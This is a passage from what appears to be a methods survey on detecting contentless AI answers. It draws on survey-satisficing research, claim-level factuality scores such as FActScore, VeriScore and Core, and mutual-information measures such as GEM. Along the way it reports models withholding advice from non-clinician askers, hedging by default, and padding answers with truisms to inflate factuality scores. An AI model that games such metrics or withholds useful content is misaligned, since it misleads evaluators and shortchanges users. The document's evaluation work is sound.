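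With free text, the tester can change who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same psychiatric cases from the perspective of a clinician, a relative or the patient, and collected 35,055 responses. Many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and gave everyone else hedged, simplified advice. Comparing the answers can show that a model leaves out content for some askers that it gives to others. But some differences are appropriate, since a patient may need plainer words or different steps than a doctor does. The tester should therefore compare the answers' recommendations rather than their wording.

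### "Don't know" answers and follow-up questions

Barge and Gehlbach suggest counting "don't know" and "not applicable" answers as another sign of satisficing, though they did not do so themselves. Many people who say "don't know" really do not know, so the useful measure is how many more of these answers there are than honest ignorance would explain.

For a model, the tester could start with questions that the model answers correctly in another format. If it gets 200 multiple-choice questions right but declines to answer 30 of them in free text, the excess rate is 15%. Some of the 200 correct answers will be lucky guesses, so the tester should ask each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and keep only the questions the model reliably gets right.

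Counting explicit refusals would still miss most contentless answers. "It depends on your circumstances" is as uninformative as "don't know", but it isn't an explicit refusal. *Recognition Without Authorization* measured something closer to this, and found that its four models used words such as "might" and "could" however clear the situation was, while the community's replies slightly favoured confident statements. A tester could count "it depends" answers together with open refusals, except when they go on to say what the answer depends on.

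Follow-up questions may separate reticence from ignorance more directly. Survey researchers call them probes and use them mainly to learn how people understood a question. Typical probes are "Why do you say that?" and "What were you thinking about?" Researchers expect 10% to 20% of the replies to be useless, so one poor reply is weak evidence of carelessness. The probe may just have been unclear.

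For a model, the tester would ask for one concrete detail. If the model answers "choose conditions that suit the basil", the tester would ask it to name one such condition. If it replies that the stems should stand in water, it had the information and left it out. If the reply is as vague as the first answer, the model may lack the information, or training may have made it avoid specific claims. The follow-up doesn't improve the first answer's score in either case, because that answer gave the asker no information.

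The main risk is that the model makes up a detail to satisfy the request. The tester has to check whether the detail is true, and can ask again in a new conversation to see whether it recurs. The conversational format may also improve the answer. *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface* (Celino and Re Calegari, 2020), a study with people, found that a chat-like survey was as reliable as an ordinary questionnaire and got better responses. Li suspects that probing has limited use when models only label text, though that doubt applies less to advice, where the asker wanted the missing detail.

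Kumar and colleagues selected situations that called for a constructive challenge and had their baseline model reply six times to each. At least one of the six replies offered such a challenge in only 7.9% of the situations. Guidance drawn from a human reply raised the figure to between 21% and 24% on a matched subset. The model could do better than its usual answer, but the guidance contained information about a good reply, which a simple request for detail would not.

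### Response time and reasoning text

Online surveys record how long people take. *Cross-cultural adjustment to the United States* applied a simple rule that flags anyone who averages less than two seconds per item. But slow respondents can be careless too. Read and colleagues (2021) identified a group of slow, inattentive respondents, over 40% of whom had taken a long break from the survey. None of the attentive respondents had been away from a question for more than ten minutes.

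Hernandez and colleagues measured whether people slow down when an item demands more. They combined this measure with average speed in three questionnaires from a large US panel, each with between 1,616 and 5,321 respondents. People who were fast overall and slowed down little on demanding items were the ones who failed the demanding attention checks. They also tended to score lower on cognitive ability and conscientiousness, as satisficing theory predicts. In two of the three questionnaires, their answers noticeably biased results on items that take a long time to answer.

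A model's response time depends on hardware and server load, so it is a poor measure of effort. The nearest substitute is the length of the reasoning that some models write before answering. A tester could rank questions by difficulty, for example by how often other models get them wrong, and measure how much longer the reasoning gets from the easiest to the hardest. A model that writes 300 words of reasoning for both has not adjusted the length to the difficulty.

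This measure has several weaknesses. Users or developers may cap the length of the reasoning, and some services display only a summary of it. A model may have learned to reason at length about anything that looks like mathematics and only briefly about requests for advice, regardless of difficulty. Long reasoning can also lead to an empty answer, just as a slow survey respondent may be distracted. Because the adjustment is a pattern across questions, it describes how a model usually behaves and cannot show that a particular answer is contentless.

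### One index from several signs

People cut corners in different ways, so Barge and Gehlbach added four signs together. Each runs from 0 to 1:

- Early exit is the share of all items left unfinished because the respondent quit.
- Nondifferentiation is the share of the grids seen in which every rating was the same.
- Skipping is the share of applicable items left blank before the respondent finished or quit.
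- Rushing is the fastest respondent's time per item divided by this respondent's time per item. It is set to 0 for anyone at or above the most common pace.

Suppose a student finishes the survey, straightlines one of three grids, skips 3 of 75 items and takes 3 seconds per item. The fastest student took 1.5 seconds per item, and the most common pace was 6. The student's index is 0 for finishing, plus 0.33 for straightlining, 0.04 for skipped items and 0.5 for speed, which totals 0.87.

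Barge and Gehlbach applied the index to two student surveys. The 20,952 students at 15 Lithuanian institutions received no payment, while about 800 final-year students at a selective US university were offered $15 or a slightly larger donation in their name. At least one sign appeared in 61% of the Lithuanian responses and 81% of the American ones. The US survey was also more than three times as long, so the payment may not explain the difference.

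The most careless respondents changed the results a great deal. Barge and Gehlbach divided everyone with an index above zero into quarters and compared the top quarter with people who showed no sign of carelessness. In the Lithuanian survey, 76% of the top quarter reported a perfect average grade, against 2.4% of the comparison group. The top quarter were also more likely to say they never studied.

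Carelessness made some data look better. Alpha for a 17-item scale rose from 0.90 among people with no sign of carelessness to 0.97 in the top quarter, because identical ratings agree perfectly. Two scales in the US survey that were unrelated among careful students correlated at 0.42 in the top quarter. This is another reason not to take a model's consistent answers as a sign of quality. In the role-playing study *Plausible but Not Valid*, models' ratings varied less within each questionnaire than people's did (a standard deviation of 0.79 against 1.19). Neither an instruction to avoid bias nor examples of real human answers closed the gap.

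A similar index could be built for models, though this is only a proposal. It could add the share of a question's parts left unanswered, the share of stock recommendations and the lack of adjustment in reasoning text. These signs don't have to correlate with each other. In Barge and Gehlbach's data, some correlated negatively because a person who quits a survey can't skip any later questions. But weighting the signs equally can let one dominate. Only 14% of the Lithuanian students quit early, yet early exit made up almost two-thirds of the top quarter's average index. A tester should therefore report each sign as well as the sum.

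Barge and Gehlbach advise running the main analyses with and without the suspect respondents, rather than deleting everyone above a certain score. Huang notes in *Targeting Panelists Who Are Chronically Providing Suboptimal Responses* that the survey industry has no widely accepted standard for removing poor responses.

### Classifiers of empty survey answers

The human text most similar to a model's contentless answers comes from open-ended survey questions, and survey researchers have built software to detect it. Early programs used fixed rules. One flagged one-word answers, so it wrongly flagged valid ones such as "furloughed" and missed "I dunno".

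The US National Center for Health Statistics developed a language model called SANDS for the task. It sorts answers into likely valid ones and four kinds of non-response: gibberish, uncertainty, refusal and answers at high risk of being unusable (Smith, Cibelli Hibben and colleagues, 2023, *Towards High-Quality Open-Ended Data*). The developers trained it on answers that people had labelled. Their five coders agreed well on gibberish, uncertainty and refusal, but less well on the boundary between valid and high-risk answers, which matters most for detecting contentless answers.

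*A Semi-Automated Nonresponse Detection for Surveys (SANDS) model for open-response data* (Cibelli Hibben, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compares the classifier with human reviewers on four questions. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Topic | Empty answers it caught | Valid answers it passed | Flagged answers that were really empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social distancing | 81% | 96% | 72% |
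| Quarantine | 73% | 95% | 78% |
| Vaccine hesitancy | 71% | 90% | 23% |
| Religion | 89% | 71% | 24% |

Although the error rates look moderate, most of the flags on answers about vaccines were wrong. Only 4% of those answers were empty, so wrongly flagging a tenth of the valid ones produced 492 false alarms, compared with 151 correct flags. On eight later questions, mostly about health, the classifier caught between 71% and 100% of empty answers and passed between 81% and 99% of valid ones. Cibelli Hibben and colleagues advise users to always review the high-risk category by hand and to check a random sample of the answers that passed.

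The classifier's mistakes show that whether an answer is empty can depend on the question. Asked what they had been thinking about when they answered questions on social distancing, some people wrote "Being normal" or "EVERYTHING". Reviewers judged these answers empty, but the classifier passed them. It also flagged "Courtesy", which reviewers accepted as a reason for keeping one's distance. Cibelli Hibben and colleagues say a possible next step is to give the classifier information about the question.

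These error rates come from people's answers, and the classifier would probably make more errors on a model's. Many empty survey answers are short, and some are gibberish or plain refusals, which are easier to recognise than a model's fluent but contentless paragraphs. A version for models would need to be trained on such paragraphs, labelled by people who could see the question.

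## Measuring how much a single answer says

Most of the survey checks need many answers from the same model, so a tester with only one answer needs another way to score its content. The easiest way is to count words. The most demanding is to split the answer into claims, check each claim against evidence and estimate how much the asker would learn from it.

### Word-level measures

Idea density is the number of propositions in a text divided by the number of words. Programs estimate the number of propositions by counting verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, since each usually expresses a claim or a link between two things. Lexical diversity, in its simplest form, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The table gives both measures for the two 25-word answers about storing basil, counted by hand without the finer rules that programs add.

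| Measure | "Stand the stems in water…" | "Basil is a delicate herb…" |
|---|---|---|
| Idea density | 12/25 = 0.48 | 14/25 = 0.56 |
| Lexical diversity | 22/25 = 0.88 | 24/25 = 0.96 |

The empty answer scores higher on both measures. Words such as "carefully" and "often" count as ideas even though they rule nothing out, and the useful answer has lower lexical diversity because it contains "the" four times. Lexical diversity also falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so comparisons are only fair between texts of similar length.

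Average surprisal measures how predictable the wording is. A language model assigns each word in the answer a probability *p*, based on the words before it. The word's surprisal is log₂(1/*p*) bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's information measure uses the same formula, but there *p* is the probability that a statement is true. Stock phrases rightly get low surprisal scores. But a useful instruction in ordinary words can also score low, while misspellings, strange metaphors and random words score high.

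*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) uses idea density and token entropy, which is related to surprisal, to measure how much substance a text has for its length. However, standard text metrics failed to capture annotators' preferences in the study.

### Specificity classifiers and ratings

A specificity classifier separates general sentences from specific ones. In 2011 Annie Louis and Ani Nenkova took training examples from newspaper articles that linguists had already annotated. When one sentence gave an example of another, they labeled the example specific and the other sentence general. A later program, Speciteller (2015), uses features that are quick to compute, such as sentence length, numbers, capital letters and how familiar the words are.

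These features accompany detail in news writing, but good advice may have few of them. A simpler rule from finance research shows the problem. It counts names of people, organisations and places, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations, then divides the total by the number of words. The useful basil answer and the empty one contain none of these, so both score zero. Adding "Basil is popular in Italy" to either answer would raise its score.

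Language models apply even this explicit rule inconsistently. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models the same 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls and asked for the ratio. The average rank correlation between models was only 0.23, where 1 means they ranked the transcripts identically. When the models were asked the vaguer question of how positive a transcript sounded, the correlation was 0.85.

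The models miscounted both the specific items and the words. The median number of specific items per transcript ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's, and the word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true length to more than double. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word counts, the average correlation rose to 0.47. In September 2026, newer models from OpenAI and Google reached a correlation of 0.61 on a sample where their predecessors had reached 0.37. Ordinary software is still a better way to get the word count for this ratio.

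In 2020, Google researchers evaluated their chatbot Meena by asking human raters whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it could follow almost anything. The overall score was the average of the two percentages. To show why sense alone was not enough, the researchers tested a dummy bot that replied "I don't know" to questions and "ok" to statements. Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. But they rated none of the dummy bot's replies specific, so its overall score was 35%.

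In the Meena ratings, however, a reply counts as "specific" if it is tied to the conversation, which is a weaker requirement than being narrow and checkable. The empty basil answer would probably pass, since it wouldn't make sense as a reply to a remark about tennis. The ratings can therefore identify replies that would fit any conversation, but not those that only restate the topic.

### Splitting an answer into atomic claims

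An atomic claim is a short statement of one fact. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced a score based on such claims in *FActScore*, because a single sentence can mix true and false information. They asked models for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into claims and checked every claim against Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over all the requests it did not decline.

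ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version, whose scores for a model came within 2% of the human ones. They assumed that the source settles each claim beyond debate, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. The last assumption is the one that causes trouble with contentless answers. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, lists the same three assumptions.

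FActScore measures precision (the share of an answer's claims that are right) but not recall (how much of what the answer should include is there). A model can therefore raise its score by saying less. In the extreme case, described in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), a model states a single safe fact and scores 1.0. That paper measures recall directly by checking explanations of motor-racing strategy against race data, which form a complete list of the relevant facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that for most questions, nobody can list everything an ideal long answer should contain.

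SAFE, a 2024 method that checks claims with Google Search, gets around this by choosing a number, *K*, of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. If an answer has *N* claims and evidence supports *S* of them, the formulas are:

precision = *S*/*N*

recall = *S*/*K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if *S* is 0

Researchers still use these definitions, for example in *FactCorrector* (2026), which corrects false claims in long answers.

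Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE extracted trivial or vague claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "All My Sons has key themes". Their method, VeriScore, keeps the formulas but counts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Three raters compared lists of claims from both methods and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

The number of verifiable claims per sentence is also a rough measure of factual density. Song and colleagues found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies, 0.92 in its answers to everyday ChatGPT prompts and 0.03 in its stories. But VeriScore doesn't count advice, because advice isn't true or false. In the useful basil answer, it would probably count only the claim that cold turns basil black and leave out the instructions the asker wanted.

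Some vagueness does lower an answer's score. Human checkers found clear support for only 55% of a sample of the claims VeriScore extracted, and a contradiction for fewer than 3%. Many of the rest were inconclusive, in some cases because the claim was too general to look up, such as one about a "systematic review" that could have been any of several. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported. It does not penalize truisms this way, because they are easy to confirm.

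Later work has mostly made the procedure faster or extended its use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore on GPT-5. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares training methods in the same set-up because researchers had previously tested them with different benchmarks and metrics.

### A worked example

Suppose *K* is 12 and someone asks two models about Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician. The first model makes 12 true claims, such as that she was a person, that she was born and that she had parents. The second makes eight specific claims, including that Lord Byron was her father and that she published notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843. It gets one claim wrong, the year of her death.

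| | Vague answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 12 | 8 |
| Supported claims | 12 | 7 |
| Precision | 12/12 = 1.0 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| Recall at *K* = 12 | 12/12 = 1.0 | 7/12 = 0.583 |
| F1@K | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The vague answer gets a perfect score although it would tell the asker almost nothing. The second model's specific answer scores lower mainly because it makes too few claims, and its mistake about the year of death matters less. As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*N* + *K*), which gives the specific answer 14/20, or 0.70. Correcting the year would raise its score only to 16/20, or 0.80. Adding any four true claims would then raise it to 1.0, even if one of them were "she was a person".

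A different *K* would not solve the problem. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims across all the tested models' answers to one type of question. If most of those models pad their answers with truisms, *K* goes up and a short, specific answer loses recall. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) calls such targets brittle because the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and how much detail the asker wants.

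### Weighting claims by how much they add

The remedy is to stop counting every claim as one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, weight each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only the obvious. Their method, Core, runs between the splitting and the checking:

1. A person or a model writes a list of "bleached" claims that are almost certain to be true of any subject in the domain. For biographies these include "the subject is a person" and "the subject exists".
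2. A trained model estimates how probable each claim in the answer is, given the bleached claims. The claim's weight is −log *p*, a formula the method derives from mutual information.
3. An optimiser picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight, leaving out any claim that follows from another in the set. This removes repetition.
4. An existing checker such as FActScore calculates precision on the claims that remain.

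The weight is a practical version of the relative information that Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined, and it treats the bleached claims as the reader's prior knowledge. In the Lovelace example, suppose each trivial claim has a probability of 0.99 and each specific one a probability of 1/64. A trivial claim then weighs about 0.014 bits and a specific one 6 bits. The vague answer's 12 claims add up to about 0.17 bits, while the specific answer's seven supported claims add up to 42 bits, provided they are independent.

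Core can also drop claims that follow from the bleached ones. If it drops all 12 trivial claims, the vague answer has no supported claims left and its F1@K falls from 1.0 to 0. If *K* stays at 12, the specific answer keeps its eight claims and its score of 0.70. In practice, a tester would also have to recalculate *K* from filtered answers.

To show that models can exploit the unweighted score, the Core paper trains Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies full of obvious statements or repetition. The scores below are percentages.

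| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4 | 5.4 |

On the plain score, GPT-2 beats a far more capable model by stating the obvious. Core reverses the order, but sometimes only by a small margin. When the researchers split the biographies into claims by another method, Mistral's normal biographies scored 48.3% with Core and its obvious ones 43.6%, so the result depends on the splitting method as well as the weights. Core can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. Mistral's normal answers to medical questions, for example, fell from 83.4% to 71.3%.

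### Surprising claims and important ones

A claim can be surprising without being useful. Core would give a high weight to the name of Lovelace's favourite horse even if the question was about her mathematics. Core has an optional relevance check that removes such claims, and other methods build importance into the score.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scores change when an answer loses its main point. One question asks which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The normal answer says Apache, and the altered one keeps the remarks on his leadership and resistance but leaves out the tribe. The altered answer is true and on topic but doesn't answer the question, so it is close to a contentless answer.

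For questions with a single answer, the deletion barely changed FActScore, which went from 82.58% to 82.75%. Wanner and colleagues then had a model list the facts in source documents that a good answer needs and mark the vital ones. The answers contained 52.44% of the vital facts before the deletion and 27.45% after it.

Despite that difference between averages, the measure does not reliably identify individual altered answers. A rule that flags any answer missing a vital fact flagged 68% of the altered answers, but also 54% of the normal ones. For open-ended requests such as biographies, it flagged 91% of the altered answers and 87% of the normal ones, because vital facts are not clearly distinct from merely useful ones.

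Jafari and colleagues replace *K* with a list of facts from retrieved sources. The instructions for compiling the list exclude general statements that apply to many things. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all facts on the list. An answer covers a fact only if a careful reader would be confident of the fact from the answer alone. For example, "Lovelace wrote things" would not cover her notes of 1843.

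The unweighted results also show that a longer answer does not necessarily contain much more of the expected content. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for each fact on the list and GPT-4o mini made 5.2. Gemini's recall was only slightly higher, at 44.4% against 42.6%, and its precision was ten points lower. All these figures depend on what the search retrieves. Most of the claims that counted against precision were neither supported nor contradicted by the retrieved evidence, so some may have been true.

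*MAD-Fact* (2025) avoids retrieval by asking several strong models the same question and giving more weight to claims that more of them make. This could backfire with contentless answers, because a platitude that every model starts with would get the highest weight. Core would give it almost no weight, so a tester who combined the two methods would need to remove the obvious claims before counting how many models agree on the rest.

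### Scoring truth and informativeness together

Weighting answers by informativeness creates a new risk of favoring a precise false answer over a vague true one. If someone asks when Lovelace published her notes, "between 1844 and 1848" is more informative than "in the nineteenth century", but it is false. The vaguer answer is true and may honestly report what the speaker knows.

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, studied this trade-off in people. They proposed that people judge an estimated range by its error relative to its width, plus a penalty for the width itself:

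L = |*t* − *m*|/*g* + *a* ln *g*

Here *t* is the true value, *m* the midpoint of the range, *g* its width and *a* the weight on informativeness. A lower score is better. With *a* set to 1 and a true year of 1843, the range 1844 to 1848 scores 3/4 + ln 4, or about 2.1. The range 1800 to 1900 contains the true year but scores 7/100 + ln 100, or about 4.7. Yaniv and Foster found that people often prefer a narrow range that just misses the true value to a very wide one that contains it. A joint score that copied these preferences would reward false precision, so a developer has to choose *a* deliberately.

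TruthfulQA is a 2021 set of 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions. Raters judge separately whether each answer is true and whether it is informative, which avoids having to weight one against the other. "I have no comment" counts as true because it asserts nothing false, but it is uninformative. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of the questions and people on 94%. Without the second score, a model that declined every question would have beaten both. But because informativeness is marked only yes or no, the score does not show how much detail a truthful answer left out.

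GRANOLA, a 2024 benchmark by Yona and colleagues, accepts answers at several levels of detail. If the full answer is a date, the year alone is also correct but earns a lower informativeness score. An ordinary benchmark, which accepts only the full date, would mark the year wrong and so encourage guessing. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, point out that this score can compare only different versions of the same answer.

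One measure estimates how far a claim narrows down the people it could describe. Suppose one person in 1,024 was born in London and one in 128 in England. "She was born in London" then carries 10 bits and "she was born in England" carries 7, so a model that gives the second answer instead of the first keeps 70% of the information. The measure doesn't account for what the asker already knows.

Goren and colleagues used this measure to test whether it is better to delete doubtful claims or make them more general. Making them more general gave a better balance between errors and retained information, improving their summary measure by up to 36%. In their work on linguistic calibration, Jiang and colleagues treat vagueness as a way to report uncertainty. They found a similar trade-off on short factual questions and trained a model to match the level of detail in its answers to its confidence.

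*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines truth and specificity in a single score. A specific claim scores 1 if the evidence supports it, a supported but more general version scores 0.6, a claim the model leaves out scores 0, and any unsupported claim scores −1. The answer's score is the average over all the claims in the original draft.

These values determine how confident a model should be before it gives the detail. If the model is certain of the general version and believes the specific one with probability *p*, the specific claim earns *p* − (1 − *p*) on average. The general claim earns 0.6, so a model that is less than 80% confident in the detail scores higher on average by giving the honest general answer.

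GPT-5.4's unedited drafts, which contained 11,705 claims, scored 0.846. Refusing whole answers lowered the score to 0.607 because it discarded good claims along with bad ones. Deleting individual doubtful claims raised the score from 0.846 to 0.902, and letting the system generalise them instead raised it slightly more, to 0.913.

The fixed 0.6 has a loophole, because any true generalisation earns it, however empty. The table shows how the two schemes would treat five answers to "Where was Lovelace born?"

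| Answer | True | Informative | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "London" | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| "England" | Yes | Partly | 0.6 |
| "I don't know" | Yes | No | 0 |
| "In her birthplace" | Yes | No | 0.6, if the scorer accepts it as a general version |
| "Paris" | No | Yes | −1 |

Automatic filters can also produce empty answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that deletes claims below a confidence threshold so that everything left is probably true. At high factuality targets, the method often deleted too much to be useful, and the usual measure counted an answer with no claims left as factual. Excluding such answers helps, but "Lovelace was a person" would still count as factual. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to work out the answer to the question.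 This test rejects "In her birthplace", but it also rejects "England", even when the model has no more specific information.

A tester could close the loophole by replacing the fixed 0.6 with the share of information that the general claim keeps. On the figures above, "England" would score 0.7 and "in her birthplace" would score 0. The tautology would then score the same as "I don't know", which is correct as a measure of content but doesn't distinguish an empty answer from an open refusal. Existing scores don't record this difference either. FActScore leaves refusals out of its average, and F1@K gives them 0, the same as an answer in which every claim is wrong. The tester would need a separate label for answers that openly say what the model doesn't know. "Somewhere in England, but I don't know the town" would get this label as well as credit for naming England.

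## Measuring whether an answer fits its own question

Weighting claims requires someone to decide which ones are obvious. Another approach is to look at what other questions the answer would fit. "Store it carefully, choose conditions that suit it and check it often" would do equally well for basil, cheese or a violin, so it barely helps a reader predict what a second informed answer about basil would contain. "Stand the stems in water and keep them out of the fridge" would be a poor answer to nearly any other question, and it makes a second informed answer about basil much easier to predict. Measures built on this idea compare an answer with a reference answer to the same question, which need not be perfect.

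### Generic replies in early chatbots

The idea first proved useful in research on chatbots. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a neural network on millions of lines of film dialogue. Its top-ranked reply to each of the messages "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know." Four stock phrases made up 32% of its replies, although only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know".

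The network chose the reply *T* with the highest probability given the message *S*. "I don't know" is a fairly likely reply to almost anything, while the probability of a specific reply is spread over many alternatives, so the stock phrase usually won. Li and colleagues subtracted a penalty for replies that are likely whatever the message:

score = log *p*(*T*|*S*) − λ log *p*(*T*)

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that after "How old are you?" the network gives "I don't know" a probability of 4% and "Twenty-five" a probability of 1%. Across all messages, the two replies have probabilities of 3% and 0.01%. The old rule picks "I don't know". With λ set to 1, the new rule compares ratios. The question makes "I don't know" only 1.3 times as likely as usual but makes "Twenty-five" 100 times as likely, so the new rule picks "Twenty-five".

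The penalty also applies to ordinary fluent language and made some replies ungrammatical, so Li and colleagues applied it only to the first few words. Their second version favours replies that make the original message easy to guess. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that "I don't know" can answer everything, so the original question is hard to recover from it. Human judges compared replies to 1,000 Twitter messages and preferred the second version to the ordinary network by a small but statistically significant margin. But they had been told to prefer specific replies, so the result doesn't show that people found the new replies more useful.

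Some of the new replies were specific but didn't make much sense. For example, one system answered "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world."

Comparing an answer with its question can also miss today's contentless answers, because an answer that only repeats the question still makes the question easy to guess. For example, "Basil is a delicate herb, so store it carefully" makes it very easy to guess that the question was about storing basil, but it doesn't explain how. Newer measures avoid this problem by testing how well the answer predicts a reference answer.

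### Pointwise mutual information

Let *x* be the answer under test and *y* the reference answer. Their pointwise mutual information is:

PMI(*x*; *y*) = log *p*(*y*|*x*) − log *p*(*y*)

The first term is the log-probability of the reference for someone who has read the answer, and the second is its log-probability for someone who hasn't. The difference is zero if reading the answer doesn't change how predictable the reference is, and negative if it makes the reference harder to predict. Averaging the difference over many answer-reference pairs gives the mutual information between answers and references. The reference stands in for the facts, so nobody has to list the possibilities that the answer rules out, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory requires.

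The data-processing inequality should also make mutual information hard to cheat. Deleting sentences, changing the tone or adding a stock introduction cannot increase the information an answer shares with the reference, unless the editor brings in new knowledge of the subject. If an editor adds that cold turns basil black, for example, the score may rightly rise, because that fact came from outside the answer.

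The inequality holds for averages, so one reworded answer may still land closer to its reference. It also applies to the true mutual information, which nobody can calculate for ordinary text, so testers have to estimate it. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that if the average estimate is never off by more than ε for any kind of reworking, then reworking can raise the average score by at most 2ε. They call the limit on estimation error a strong condition, because a model may estimate badly on text unlike anything it has seen.

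### GEM, step by step

In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to supply the probabilities. They wanted a way to reward careful reviewers of scientific papers when nobody can check whether a review is right. As an example, they compare a human review and a GPT-4 review of the same paper. The human reviewer objects that researchers already know how to learn symmetric functions and cites a textbook exercise. GPT-4's review calls the paper's narrow focus both a strength and a weakness and recommends "a broader empirical evaluation", advice that would suit many papers.

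Lu and colleagues scored each review by how probable it made another review of the same paper. On papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, human reviews scored highest on average, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned this method into a general measure, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, or GEM. It has four steps:

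1. A language model rewrites the answer and the reference in one plain format, so that a shared writing style does not count as shared information. For reviews, each line begins with a phrase such as "The reviewer appreciates" or "The reviewer criticizes".
2. A second model reads the rewritten answer and calculates the log-probability of the rewritten reference, one token at a time.
3. The same model calculates the log-probability of the reference again without seeing the answer.
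4. The tester subtracts the second figure from the first, and averages the differences over all the pairs.

The subtraction is new. It removes the effect of some references being longer or harder to predict than others, without changing how two answers rank against the same reference.

The instruction for the rewriting step may need to change outside peer review. Xu and colleagues wanted to compare reviewers' judgements, so they told the model to leave out details of the reviewed paper, such as its topic, methods and findings. The same instruction would remove any mention of water or the fridge from an answer about basil. To measure advice, a tester needs an instruction that removes style but keeps the details.

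A variant called GEM-S gives the model a synopsis in both calculations, so the score counts only what the answer adds to the synopsis. For reviews, the synopsis is the paper's abstract. For answers to questions, the natural choice would be the question and its obvious assumptions, the same baseline used to define a contentless answer.

The table uses invented log-probabilities for a reference answer about storing basil.

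| What the model reads first | Log-probability | GEM | Log-probability with the question added | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | −120 | | −116 | |
| Vague answer | −117 | 3 | −115.5 | 0.5 |
| Specific answer | −95 | 25 | −94 | 22 |

With natural logarithms, a score of 3 means that the vague answer makes the reference about 20 times more probable. This may be only because the answer identifies the subject as basil. When the model is also given the question, the vague answer's score drops to 0.5. The specific answer keeps most of its score because the question does not include the fact that the stems belong in water.

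### GEM's experiments

Xu and colleagues first compared GEM's scores with an instructor's grades. Students in a machine-learning course had written about 180 reviews of one another's project proposals, and the instructor graded each review A, B or C. The rank correlation with the grades was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o prompted to rate the reviews directly. Without the rewriting step, GEM's correlation was 0.30. BLEU, an older measure that counts word sequences shared with the reference, was almost uncorrelated with the grades.

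They then altered human reviews of 300 ICLR papers in six ways. The first three changes remove content, so a good measure should give the altered reviews lower scores. The last three add no content, so scores should not rise. The figures are changes in the average score, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
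| Fill those gaps with uninformative sentences | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Add stock introductory sentences | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

Claude 3 Sonnet wrote fluent, on-topic reviews after seeing only each paper's abstract. These reviews are the closest match to contentless answers. GPT-4o rated them well above the human reviews, while GEM and GEM-S scored them lower. GEM-S penalised them three times as much as GEM did because it gives no credit for repeating the abstract.

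Even so, the differences are too small to reliably tell which kind of review a single example is. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen human review would score higher than a randomly chosen abstract-only one about 66% of the time on GEM-S and 55% of the time on GEM, where 50% is chance. The method is much better suited to comparing two models over hundreds of answers than to flagging a single answer.

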